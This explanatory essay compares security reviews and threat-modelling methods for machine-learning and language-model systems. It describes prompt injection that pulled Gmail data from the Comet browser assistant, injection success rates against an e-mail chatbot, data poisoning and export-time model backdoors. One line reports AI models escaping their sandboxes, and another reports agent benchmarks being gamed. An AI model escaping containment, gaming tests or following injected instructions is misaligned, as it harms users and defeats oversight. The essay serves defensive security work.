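Finding 3 in Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* shows why some cases are mixed. A YOLOv7 settings file lists the layers of a model, and the program passes parts of that list to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker who replaces a list of numbers with a command can take control of the machine when someone trains the model. A programmer could replace `eval` with something safer. Trail of Bits instead proposes rewriting each model description as ordinary code, so that the program no longer needs to interpret the file.

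Finding 10 concerns tracing, in which a program records the operations a model performs on a sample input and saves the recording as the exported model. The recording omits any path the original model takes only on other inputs. An attacker could publish a model that behaves well in tests but badly once exported. The reviewers used a checking tool to find an input for which the original and exported models produced different outputs.

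Reading code can therefore reveal flaws, and sometimes a scanner can too. Trail of Bits credits its custom rules for Semgrep, a static analysis tool, with finding the use of pickle. This is a partial exception to McGraw's claim in *Getting Past the Bug Parade* that scanning tools can't automate the search for flaws, though he allowed that some of his own company's rules found defects that looked as much like flaws as bugs. A rule can detect pickle because experts already know the danger and the code contains a recognisable function call. A scanner has no such call to match when the flaw is that a stranger can relabel the training images.

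The code reviewers had seen the threat model, and nobody knows what they would have found without it, so the two stages are not a controlled comparison. Crighton and colleagues rated eleven of the twelve findings as highly difficult to exploit, which means that an attacker would need privileged access, complex technical knowledge or another weakness. YOLOv7's maintainers never replied to the company, and the problems were still unfixed when it published them in November 2023.

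### A larger review: WhatsApp

Trail of Bits later used a similar approach on a system that was about to launch. WhatsApp wanted to offer AI summaries of private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Meta (2025) describes a design that processes the messages in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator shouldn't be able to see into.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) sets out trust zones, attackers and scenarios before its findings, as the YOLOv7 review did. It took twelve weeks of effort, three times as much as the YOLOv7 review. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational.

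One high-severity issue was that "remote attestation lacks freshness guarantees". In remote attestation, the server sends the phone a signed statement of what software it is running. If the statement doesn't include a new random number chosen by the phone, an attacker who has stolen the server's temporary keys can keep reusing an old statement. This is a design flaw because the exchange between phone and server is missing a step. A related problem is closer to a bug. According to zabuqasem's summary in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the system trusted the version number the server's firmware reported about itself instead of the one in a certificate from the chip's maker.

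NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system separately at about the same time, mainly by reading source code. The review took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider (2026). heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* reports 21 findings from NCC Group and adds them to Trail of Bits' 28 to get 49, although the total may count some problems twice. NCC Group's longer review and fewer findings don't show that threat modelling is more efficient, because the firms had different scopes, both read code, and each decided for itself what counted as one finding. Meta addressed the issues in Trail of Bits' report before release, according to CyberInsider.

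### What each kind of code-level testing examines

Static analysis examines a program's text, so it can find every call to `eval` in a few minutes, including calls in code that rarely runs. But it often can't determine whether an attacker could control a call's input, so it raises false alarms.

Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on strange or damaged inputs and records crashes. It would be a natural way to find the YOLOv7 crash caused by malformed images. But a poisoned model doesn't crash when it classifies a death cap as edible, so an ordinary fuzzer would record nothing.

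Penetration testers attack the installed system from outside, and may find an open port or a default password that appears in neither the code nor the diagram. In a message to the Secure Coding mailing list, McGraw wrote that poor decisions about the installed software can completely sidestep code review and architectural risk analysis. He ranked penetration testing third among his recommended practices, behind those two.

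Code-level testing has found many bugs in machine learning frameworks. Most frameworks let users write in Python but do the heavy calculations in C++, where a mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. *Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei et al., 2022) fuzzed PyTorch and TensorFlow using examples from documentation, existing tests and published models. It found 49 bugs, 38 of which developers confirmed as previously unknown. *IvySyn* (Christou et al., 2023) fed extreme values directly to the C++ routines. When a routine crashed, the tool tried to write a Python program that triggered the same crash, to check that a framework user could cause it. It found 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

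Skilled people also find such bugs by hand. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) mentions a new employee who, in their first month, found two memory bugs in NVIDIA's Triton, a server program that companies can use to run YOLOv7. Attackers could reach both bugs over a network. The 2023 review could not have found them because it covered only YOLOv7's own code. A design review could still have recommended isolating the server, which would limit the damage from undiscovered bugs.

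For some programs, code-level testing deserves most of the effort. David LeBlanc wrote in Microsoft's *Implementation vs. Design Defects*, a post from about 2007, that the threat model for the part of Word that reads documents amounted to "Don't have implementation errors". He suggested going straight to fuzzing and fixing bugs. Threat modelling was much more important for network protocols, because other people's software depends on them and they are very hard to change. An improved Windows login protocol took about ten years to become a reasonable default.

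LeBlanc's distinction also applies to machine learning. The library that decodes uploaded photographs is like Word's document reader and should get plenty of fuzzing. The decision to train on a public collection affects every later version of the model, so it needs a design review before anyone builds on it.

### AI systems that find bugs

AI has made code-level testing much cheaper. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended a two-year contest for systems that find and repair bugs automatically. In the final, the systems found 54 of the bugs the organisers had planted, about 77%, and repaired 43. They also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted.

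Companies now use AI this way on their own products. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in 2026 that AI-assisted testing had found 75 security issues across more than 130 products. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* notes that this was far above the company's usual monthly rate. The issues led to 26 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It is hard to know how thorough the search was without a count of the false alarms and the issues the AI missed.

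False alarms waste a lot of engineers' time because most code is safe. Suppose a company checks 10,000 suspicious pieces of code, of which 100 are vulnerable. A tool that catches 90% of the vulnerable pieces and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so more than four out of five warnings will be false. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a benchmark of 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages that tests whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks dangerous. A system that proves each bug by triggering it can avoid most false alarms, but it may not report real bugs that it can't trigger.

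There is less evidence on whether AI can find design flaws. DARPA planted its bugs in code, and the AWS benchmark consists of code samples, so neither tested whether AI can detect a design flaw such as letting strangers edit the training data.

But AI agents have exploited design flaws in practice. When OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, they took advantage of the shared package server as well as the bugs in it. An AI system that reads a project's documentation along with its code could probably also ask where the mushroom site's photographs come from. It would have more trouble with facts that nobody has written down, such as whether the spam filter's customers ever check their spam folders.

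### Are half of all security defects flaws?

Advocates of design review often say that about half of security defects are design flaws. If this were true, a company that only tested code would ignore about half of its security defects.

The claim that design flaws account for 50% of security problems comes largely from McGraw. InformIT's *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, which reproduces a 2006 textbook chapter, opens with the figure but gives no data for it. In *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, McGraw based it on his own experience and Microsoft's. His company was still using it years later, in a slide that put "50%" under both a list of bugs and a list of flaws (Cigital, 2012).

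When a reader asked LeBlanc what percentage of Microsoft's defects came from design, he gave no figure and said the number varied a lot between programs. He also doubted that a simple count was very useful, because a few design defects could take more work to correct than dozens of coding errors.

The best available count comes from three large open-source programs, Chromium (a browser), Thunderbird (an e-mail program) and the PHP interpreter. In *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities*, Santos, Tarrit and colleagues (2019) collected 2,386 published vulnerabilities and kept the 1,780 they could trace to a valid public record in the project. Two experts read the reports and fixes to decide whether each vulnerability involved a "security tactic", a standard design measure such as checking inputs or permissions.

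| Program | Vulnerabilities analysed | Involving a security tactic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 949 | 403 | 42.5% |
| PHP | 163 | 63 | 38.7% |
| Thunderbird | 668 | 255 | 38.2% |
| All three | 1,780 | 721 | 40.5% |

Many of the vulnerabilities in the 40.5% are not design flaws. Santos and colleagues include designs that leave out a necessary tactic or choose the wrong one, but also good designs that programmers implemented badly. The faulty check for YouTube addresses in YOLOv7 is a bug and would fall into the last group, as do about 64% of the weakness types in their catalogue.

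If the 721 vulnerabilities were divided in the same proportions as the catalogue, about 15% of all the vulnerabilities would be flaws. This is a rough guess, since some types of weakness are much more common than others, but it suggests that flaws make up well below half of the published vulnerabilities in programs like these.

Published vulnerabilities are a biased sample, though. Security researchers have many tools for finding bugs and few for finding flaws. A vendor may also treat a flaw as a deliberate choice, as Anyscale did with Ray. The true share of flaws could therefore be higher than in the catalogue. None of the three programs is a machine learning system, where training data can introduce flaws that a browser doesn't have.

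The boundary between bugs and flaws is also unclear. When Santos and colleagues compared the experts' judgements with a classification based on the catalogue, the two agreed on 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the program. On YOLOv7, leaving out the missing tests, flaws make up 27% of the findings if the three mixed cases count as bugs and 55% if they count as flaws, so a reviewer could reach "half" by reclassifying those three.

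Evidence on the related claim that flaws take more work to fix is weak. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics* (Santos, Peruma and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of the same programs, measured how many lines each fix changed. In Thunderbird, fixes to vulnerabilities involving tactics changed 113 lines on average, compared with 93 for the others. The differences in Chromium and PHP were not statistically significant. This doesn't refute LeBlanc, because most kinds of tactical vulnerability are coding mistakes. Counting changed lines also leaves out much of the work of a redesign, such as years of supporting an old protocol that customers still use.

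The half-and-half claim is therefore a practitioner's estimate and a poor basis for dividing a company's budget. Flaws would still matter even if there were few of them, since one poisoned source can affect every answer a model gives about death caps.

### Can a system pass a security test?

Many AI companies rely on tests of the finished system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes three kinds in *AI security testing*. Testers can run a conventional penetration test, check that the model still performs well on a test set, or attack the model to see whether it misbehaves. The last is part of red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. A benchmark is a standard set of such tests that produces a score.

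Anyone can repeat a benchmark, and buyers can compare its results more easily than those of a design review. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that measures how safely a system answers ordinary test prompts, then adds known techniques for getting past its safety training and measures again by the same criteria. If the share of safe answers falls from 95% to 70%, for example, a buyer can compare that 25-point drop with another product's.

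McGraw's objection to relying on tests predates modern AI. In ADTmag's *Security beyond the Badness-ometers* (2006), he called standard security tests "badness-ometers", whose readings run from "deep trouble" to "who knows?". A test can reveal a problem, but if it finds nothing, the system may be secure or the test may have been too weak. He thought such tests were better than nothing, but he didn't think passing them made a system secure.

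A little probability shows how much a clean result can establish. Suppose a company tries $n$ attacks, chosen at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. If a fraction $p$ of the collection would succeed, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failed attacks, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the collection would work. But that limit doesn't cover attacks from outside the collection, which an attacker can keep inventing until one succeeds.

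In May 2026 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning applied the argument to AI in *No Security Meter for AI*. Its summary for subscribers makes three main criticisms of benchmarks: publishing a benchmark can put its questions into later training data, benchmarks measure narrow performance while security depends on the whole system, and some benchmarks are easy to cheat. The institute cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for nearly perfect scores without completing any tasks.

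Some tests have also become too easy for AI. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), a company that sells red teaming says its agents beat every public benchmark of hacking ability within four weeks, and that it considered those benchmarks useless by the end of 2025. The company wants tests that use longer attacks in realistic environments and record the effort each attack takes. Such tests would better measure what AI can do to other systems, but not how secure the AI itself is.

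The institute's alternative is to clean up what it calls "WHAT piles", the data that models learn from, and to judge AI makers partly by their processes. Software companies already assess their processes with the Building Security In Maturity Model, which records the security practices a company follows. McGraw helped create it, so his support for the approach is unsurprising. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still ship an insecure product.

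The institute is right that no score can certify a system as secure, but neither can a design review. If a reviewer finds no flaws, the design may be secure, the diagram may be inaccurate, or the reviewer may have had too little imagination, so McGraw's "who knows?" applies here too.

### The case for testing

The best argument for testing is that it can demonstrate a failure, while a design review usually identifies only a possible one. The YOLOv7 threat model lists 13 ways someone might attack the system but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. A manager can reasonably question whether anyone would try them, but would find it harder to dismiss a test showing that an exported model and the original produce different outputs from the same input.

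The difference matters even more for language models, because nobody can predict from a diagram whether a model will obey a malicious instruction. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, before launching it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the testers used a threat model to guide their work, then demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail. Without the tests, Perplexity could have replied that its model would probably ignore such instructions.

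A working attack can also persuade people who control the budget. McGraw conceded on the Secure Coding mailing list that one can help when executives don't yet understand the problem, although he considered penetration testing a bad way to start work on software security. A company can also easily rerun the same attacks after every update, while a new design review takes days of experts' time.

But fixing a demonstrated failure may leave its cause in place. Perplexity could have blocked those four techniques and remained vulnerable to a fifth. Trail of Bits attributed all four to a broader failure to treat outside content as untrusted input. Correcting that requires a design change, which the testers can then test with new attacks.

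Some design risks are easy to test once someone has thought of them. Carlini and colleagues had already tested the YOLOv7 expired-domain scenario by buying expired domains and logging the requests that still arrived.

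## How do the other review methods compare, and what do they miss?

A team can test for a risk only after someone has thought of it. The nine-component method helps by listing things that go wrong in machine learning. STRIDE, a much more common method, lists six general kinds of attack instead, and researchers have been adapting it to AI since about 2021.

### STRIDE, element by element

Reviewers apply STRIDE's six threats to a data-flow diagram one element at a time, but not every threat applies to every type of element. The right-hand column lists the pairings of threats and element types from Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

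| Threat | Example on the mushroom site | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in as the site's administrator | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | An intruder changes labels in the site's own copy of the collection | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | A user denies having changed a label, and no record proves otherwise | External entities, processes |
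| Information disclosure | A visitor finds out where another visitor took a photograph | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Someone uploads huge images until the site stops responding | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | A visitor runs commands on the server through a file name | Processes |

A diagram with $E$ external entities, $P$ processes, $S$ data stores and $F$ data flows therefore has

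$$2E + 6P + 3(S + F)$$

pairs to consider. Suppose the mushroom site's diagram has two external entities (the visitors and the public collection), three processes, two data stores and seven flows. That makes 49 pairs.

For each pair, the reviewers consult a threat tree, which divides a general threat into specific ones. The reference book on STRIDE has 12 trees, and the tree for denial of service has 20 end points, including those taken from other trees. Before they start, the reviewers write down their assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen in on the network. They discard any threat that the assumptions rule out and write up the rest. To save time, they may analyse one of several similar elements and apply the result to the others.

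This procedure could miss the mushroom site's worst flaw, depending on how the reviewers draw the public collection. If they draw it as an external entity, they will ask whether someone could impersonate it or deny having sent something, but not whether its labels are true. The download will also pass, because nobody alters the labels on the way. If they draw the collection as a data store instead, they must consider tampering, and will probably think of strangers who edit labels.

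Experienced reviewers would not follow the table so literally. Zhang and colleagues, for example, apply ordinary STRIDE to a pedestrian detection system and pair its threats with controls specific to machine learning. They already knew what to look for, whereas the adaptations of STRIDE are mainly for reviewers who don't.

### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, start from assets, the things a team wants to protect. In their method, STRIDE-AI, reviewers list the assets that a project creates or uses at each stage, from collecting data to running the model. The assets listed in *STRIDE AI*, a set of slides on the method, include training and test data, the model's parameters, and the settings and results of training.

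The reviewers then borrow failure mode and effects analysis from reliability engineering. For each asset, they ask how it could fail and what would follow. They match each failure to one of six security properties, and then to the STRIDE threat that violates that property. On the mushroom site, the labels are an asset that can fail by being wrong. Wrong labels violate integrity, so the matching threat is tampering. The reviewers reach this threat no matter how they have drawn the public collection.

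The drawback is that reviewers have more to examine and need to know how each asset can fail. Mauri and Damiani illustrate the method on an application from a European research project. Such an example can show that people can follow the steps, but not how many threats they would miss.

An unrelated paper from May 2026, also named *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), keeps STRIDE's six letters but gives each a new meaning. For example, tampering becomes poisoning of the data or model, elevation of privilege becomes getting past a model's safety training, and repudiation becomes the loss of records that would connect a harmful output to its cause.

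They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' e-mails. The review identified instructions hidden in e-mails as a serious risk. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they cleaned the incoming text and marked where each e-mail began and ended, 15% succeeded. These controls helped against these prompts, but the result is weak evidence for the review method, because anyone who had heard of prompt injection could have suggested the same controls, and no other reviewers examined the chatbot for comparison.

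Shostack already wanted people to name and version such threat models so that they could discuss them precisely when he wrote about Microsoft's machine learning guidance in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020). More than one method is now called "STRIDE-AI", so anyone who reports using it needs to specify whose version they used.

### Attack graphs

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, but real attacks often combine several weaknesses. An attack graph shows how an attacker could move from one weakness to the next. A program called MulVAL draws these graphs for computer networks, and Bitton, Maman and colleagues extended it to cover machine learning in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021).

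A MulVAL user supplies facts about a network, such as which programs run on each machine and which machines can connect. A set of rules describes what each attack requires and what the attacker gains from it. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds any new facts that follow, and repeats until there are no more to add.

Ordinary MulVAL treats a training file like any other file. Bitton and colleagues added rules for attacks on models, and facts that connect a model to its training data, labels and monitoring. One poisoning rule requires that the attacker can change the training data and labels, has similar data to practise on, and can send the model a few queries. The model must also retrain regularly, or the altered data would never reach it.

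Their worked example is a company that retrains a model every hour. The program found two ways to make the model misclassify an input.

1. Direct attack: the attacker poses as a customer, sends the model many queries and uses its answers to design an input that fools it.
2. Poisoning: the attacker takes over the company's web server, uses it to reach the database of training data, changes the data through a second weakness, and waits for the model to retrain.

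The risk of each path is its impact multiplied by the probability of every step:

$$\text{direct: } 0.33 \times 0.61 \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{poisoning: } 0.66 \times 0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \approx 0.10.$$

Poisoning has twice the impact but depends on three weaknesses, so Bitton and colleagues recommend dealing with the direct attack first.

This ranking is fragile. The last probability in the poisoning path is 0.35, for an attack with "low" performance, but the paper's general formula gives 0.71 for low performance and 0.35 for high. The formula is probably wrong, since an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. With 0.71, however, poisoning would score 0.203, just above the direct attack's 0.201, and the recommendation would reverse. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, although an attacker skilled enough to take over the web server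 is probably good at attacking databases too.

The graph is more useful than the scores. A team can delete one fact, such as the firewall rule that lets the web server reach the database, and see which paths disappear. The team may find one change that blocks several attacks.

The program can find only combinations of attacks that someone has written rules for. It also needs accurate facts about a network that may change every week. The mushroom site's feedback loop would not appear in the graph unless someone wrote a rule for a visitor who believes a wrong answer and uploads it.

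### PHANTOM-B

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, July 2026) offers a much shorter method for teams that use language models. The method has eight letters and fits on a card the size of a credit card. The right-hand column shows the method applied to the baker's e-mail assistant.

| Letter | What can go wrong | In the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P: prompt injection | The model follows instructions in text it was supposed to read | A stranger's e-mail makes it send out the payroll file |
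| H: hallucination | The model's output contradicts facts or common sense | A summary includes an order that nobody placed |
| A: anthropomorphization | People treat the model as if it had human intentions | The designers tell it to keep secrets and expect it to feel guilty if it doesn't |
| N: non-explainability | Nobody can say why the model gave an answer, and its own explanation may be invented | The baker can't find out why it turned down a customer |
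| T: training issues | The training data were poor or poisoned | It recommends a flour supplier because of planted web pages |
| O: over-reliance | People let the model act without enough checking | The baker sends its drafts without reading them |
| M: missing security engineering | The team has neglected ordinary security work | Anyone who guesses a web address can read the assistant's logs |
| B: biases | The model treats groups of people differently | It writes colder replies to customers with foreign names |

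Shostack intends the eight items in PHANTOM-B as prompts to help a team think of particular problems, without worrying about which letter each problem belongs to. The list mixes different kinds of problem, since prompt injection is an attack, hallucination is a fault in the model, and over-reliance is a mistake by its users. Shostack had made the same complaint about the Berryville Institute's list, but the mixing matters less in eight prompts for discussion than in that list's 78 numbered risks.

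He left out threats to companies that train models, and all controls, which he thinks change faster than the threats. He also left out most of what STRIDE already covers, so a team needs both methods. The letter M is a reminder to do the STRIDE work. A team that used only the card would have just that one letter to cover everything from weak passwords to malicious model files.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) explains that clients wanted something quicker to teach than the existing catalogues. Teams using those catalogues often found threats that STRIDE would have found anyway. The white paper compares PHANTOM-B, Shostack's own method, with six alternatives. He rates PHANTOM-B low for both effort and detail, and the Berryville Institute's analysis of language models high for both. He considers that analysis best for people who train models. The blog's *Strategy for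 threat modeling AI* also recommends it for them, and suggests MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, for companies that run or rent a model.

These ratings are the opinion of someone who sells training in threat modelling. He rates the effort to learn one competitor, MAESTRO, as "very high" and marks most of its other columns "not evaluated". The white paper contains no experiment on how well PHANTOM-B works.

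### Three methods tried on one system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues compared methods on a real system. To choose the methods, they searched a database of academic papers in June 2025 and found 337. They kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts. They wanted methods that were designed for generative AI and that somebody had already tried in a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the second condition to get a third. They excluded Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI, one of the eight, because it was made for earlier kinds of machine learning.

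The three methods were:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework, which groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn, short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", which sorts known attacks by those three targets and gives advice on priorities and controls.
- ThreatFinderAI, a program whose users add AI assets such as prompts and pretrained models to a data-flow diagram. It then helps them build attack graphs from public catalogues of attacks, including MITRE ATLAS.

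The researchers applied each method to a system that a small company built to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and write market reports for them. The company rented its language models from Microsoft's cloud service. The system had ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities, which would give 166 pairs of element and threat category under STRIDE. The researchers looked only at four processes that used AI and the 11 flows into and out of them, because these were more likely to have threats specific to generative AI.

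They then compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for applications that use language models. One of the ten, which concerns the stored numerical representations that some systems search, didn't apply. The table shows how many of the 15 processes and flows each method marked as exposed.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0 | 4 | 4 |
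| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Supply chain (flaws in other people's models and software) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and model poisoning | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling (trusting what the model writes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (giving the model too much power) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage of the system's hidden instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaknesses in stored representations | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
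| Misinformation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine risks that applied, and the other methods covered four. No method covered the remaining five, which include some of the most serious flaws in deployed systems. One is excessive agency, which means giving a system too much power. This is why the baker's assistant could send her payroll file to a stranger. Another is trusting the model's output, as a program did when the handwritten database command worked on the mushroom site. A third is supply chain risk, such as model files that run code.

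Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, but it covered the same four risks as ADMIn. Its main advantage was marking more places where information could leak.

The zeros may overstate how much the methods miss. When the researchers weren't sure that a threat matched an OWASP risk, they didn't count it. A different team might have counted some elevation-of-privilege threats as excessive agency. A good reviewer would also notice problems that the chosen method doesn't mention. The OWASP list also has gaps. For example, it has no entry for feedback loops, so a method that found one wouldn't have scored any higher. The study covers one system, and nobody checked the results against successful attacks.

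Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the three analyses and rated the methods. They had not used the methods, so their ratings show which results they liked but not how easy the methods are to use. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including the one about the effort of regular use. The developers gave ADMIn lower marks for finding important threats. One likely reason is that a third of it concerns attacks on models, and the company doesn't build models. All three methods got their lowest marks for threats that involve people's behaviour.

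The developers still learned from the exercise. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. The developers asked for templates, a short training session and a connection to the software they use to assign tasks.

### How many threats do reviewers miss?

The OWASP comparison measured what the methods contain. The best figures on how much of a method's content its users manage to apply come from a 2015 study by Scandariato and colleagues, in which 57 master's students used STRIDE on an online publishing system for newspapers.

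In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures on security analysis, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish. Two experts then judged the 260 threats that the teams reported, and disagreed on fewer than 4%. They counted correct threats ($TP$), wrong ones ($FP$) and applicable ones that a team had missed ($FN$), and calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

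Average precision was 81%, so about one reported threat in five was wrong. Average recall was only 36%; the typical team found 21 threats and missed 39.

In the third year, four new teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. The analysis took about 74 hours per team instead of 25.

Individual teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, and another found 8 of 60. The best team also reported the most wrong threats, 15, which suggests that thoroughness and false alarms go together. Spending more hours didn't reliably help. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, while students in general seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A team's confidence is therefore poor evidence that its review is complete.

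Professionals might do better than students, though these students had more training than most people at Microsoft, who had at most two hours. The count also gives every threat equal weight, so a team that found the one important threat but missed 39 minor ones would score badly.

For machine learning, the biggest limitation is how the experts counted misses. They used STRIDE's own threat trees as the full list, so a threat absent from the trees could not count as missed. A team could have scored 100% and overlooked every flaw in the training data. Suppose a method's catalogue covers a share $c$ of the real threats, and its users find a share $r$ of what the catalogue covers. If they find nothing else, they find $cr$ of the total. With ADMIn's four risks out of nine and the students' 36%, that would be

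$$\frac{4}{9} \times 0.36 = 0.16.$$

The 16% combines figures from two very different studies, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate of AI threat modelling. But the calculation shows why a longer catalogue may help less than expected. The added length raises $c$, but it may lower $r$ if reviewers get tired or lost. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed their students, who missed the most in the categories with the longest trees.

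A second team may be a better use of time than a longer list. If two teams each missed 64% of threats independently, they would both miss only 41%. Real teams tend to overlook the same difficult threats, so the gain would be smaller. A second team using the same catalogue also wouldn't help with threats missing from it. Finding those requires people who know different things, such as an engineer who understands the training program and someone who talks to the customers.

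### Do diagrams help?

STRIDE and most of its adaptations depend on a data-flow diagram, which takes time to draw. The results of two experiments appear to conflict on whether the diagram is worth the effort.

In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people security questions about an application made of many small services. Their answers were 41% more correct when they had a data-flow diagram. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to pick out the real threats from a list of real and invented ones. When the students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data-flow diagram made no significant difference, though the students thought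 it was useful.

The results are compatible, because a diagram can help people understand an unfamiliar application but add little for those who already have another picture of it. The experiments also used different tasks, and neither measured whether diagrams help people think of new threats, which the mushroom site's reviewers need to do.

Sion, Yskout and colleagues point out in *Security Threat Modeling* that the standard diagram has only five types of element, which makes it easy to learn but has significant drawbacks. For machine learning, the reviewers would also need to show who chose the labels, how often the model retrains, and what people do with its answers. The arrow from the public collection to the mushroom site looks the same whether experts or strangers wrote the labels. A few words beside the arrow would show the difference, and would probably be more useful than a second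 diagram.

### Can a program write the threat model?

Programs have long been able to list threats. An early Microsoft prototype generated a very long list from a diagram, and users had to remove everything that didn't apply. Its successor instead matched each element of the diagram with the STRIDE threats to consider. According to Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), researchers have mostly studied the features of such tools. They instead showed 15 practitioners the reports that two tools generated for a healthcare system and asked which information they could act on.

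Language models can read descriptions and diagrams, so they might produce shorter and more relevant threat lists. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) built *ASTRIDE*, a threat modeling system for applications that use AI agents. It adds an "A" to STRIDE for attacks on agents, such as prompt injection and tricking an agent into misusing a tool. Three models that can read images examine a diagram separately. A fourth model compares their answers, resolves disagreements and writes the final threat model with suggested controls.

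The three models learned from about 1,200 examples generated by another program, each a diagram with its threats and controls. The evaluation first measures how closely the models' answers match such examples. A model can score well on this and still miss threats in a real system, because generated diagrams are tidy and their labels include only threats the generator could produce. The system also can't detect errors in a diagram. If nobody has drawn the path from the mushroom site's visitors to the public collection, all four models will work from the same incomplete diagram.

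Threat analysis also takes time because people must confirm each threat, and it has no agreed finishing point, as Mbaka and Tuma (2024) note in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*. They planned an experiment on whether advice from a language model helps people confirm threats, and ran a pilot with 41 students. Such advice could also make people less careful. Shostack describes a student who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

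There seems to be no published comparison of language models and experienced reviewers on the same machine learning system, with both checked against its known flaws. The models have also improved greatly since these studies, so poor results from 2024 or 2025 would be weak evidence about current ones. A fair test could hide a few flaws in realistic designs, including some that can be found only by asking the staff, and measure precision and recall for both groups. Until someone does this, a team can reasonably use a model to suggest threats but has no measurements to justify replacing the reviewers with it.

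### What practitioners do, and what regulators ask for

Many large companies review designs. Scandariato and colleagues cite a study by McGraw in which 35 of 51 well-known firms did risk-based design reviews. These firms had security programmes worth studying, so the share among ordinary companies is probably lower. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) interviewed practitioners about threat modelling for the Dutch national cyber security centre. They later avoided giving percentages because they had interviewed too few people for precise figures to be meaningful.

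People who build machine learning systems seem less prepared to secure them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies. One study of 28 organisations found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Another found that 72 practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because making the product work came first. A third interviewed 21 people and found that few had come across attacks on machine learning or the tools for studying them.

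Kakkad and colleagues ran their own survey of 12 professionals. Those who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. Only four of the eight who had used neural networks saw possible security problems in the type most often used for images, the field where adversarial examples are best known. With 12 people and six separate comparisons, some of these patterns could easily be due to chance, but they fit the earlier studies and support McGraw's advice to bring in someone from outside the design team.

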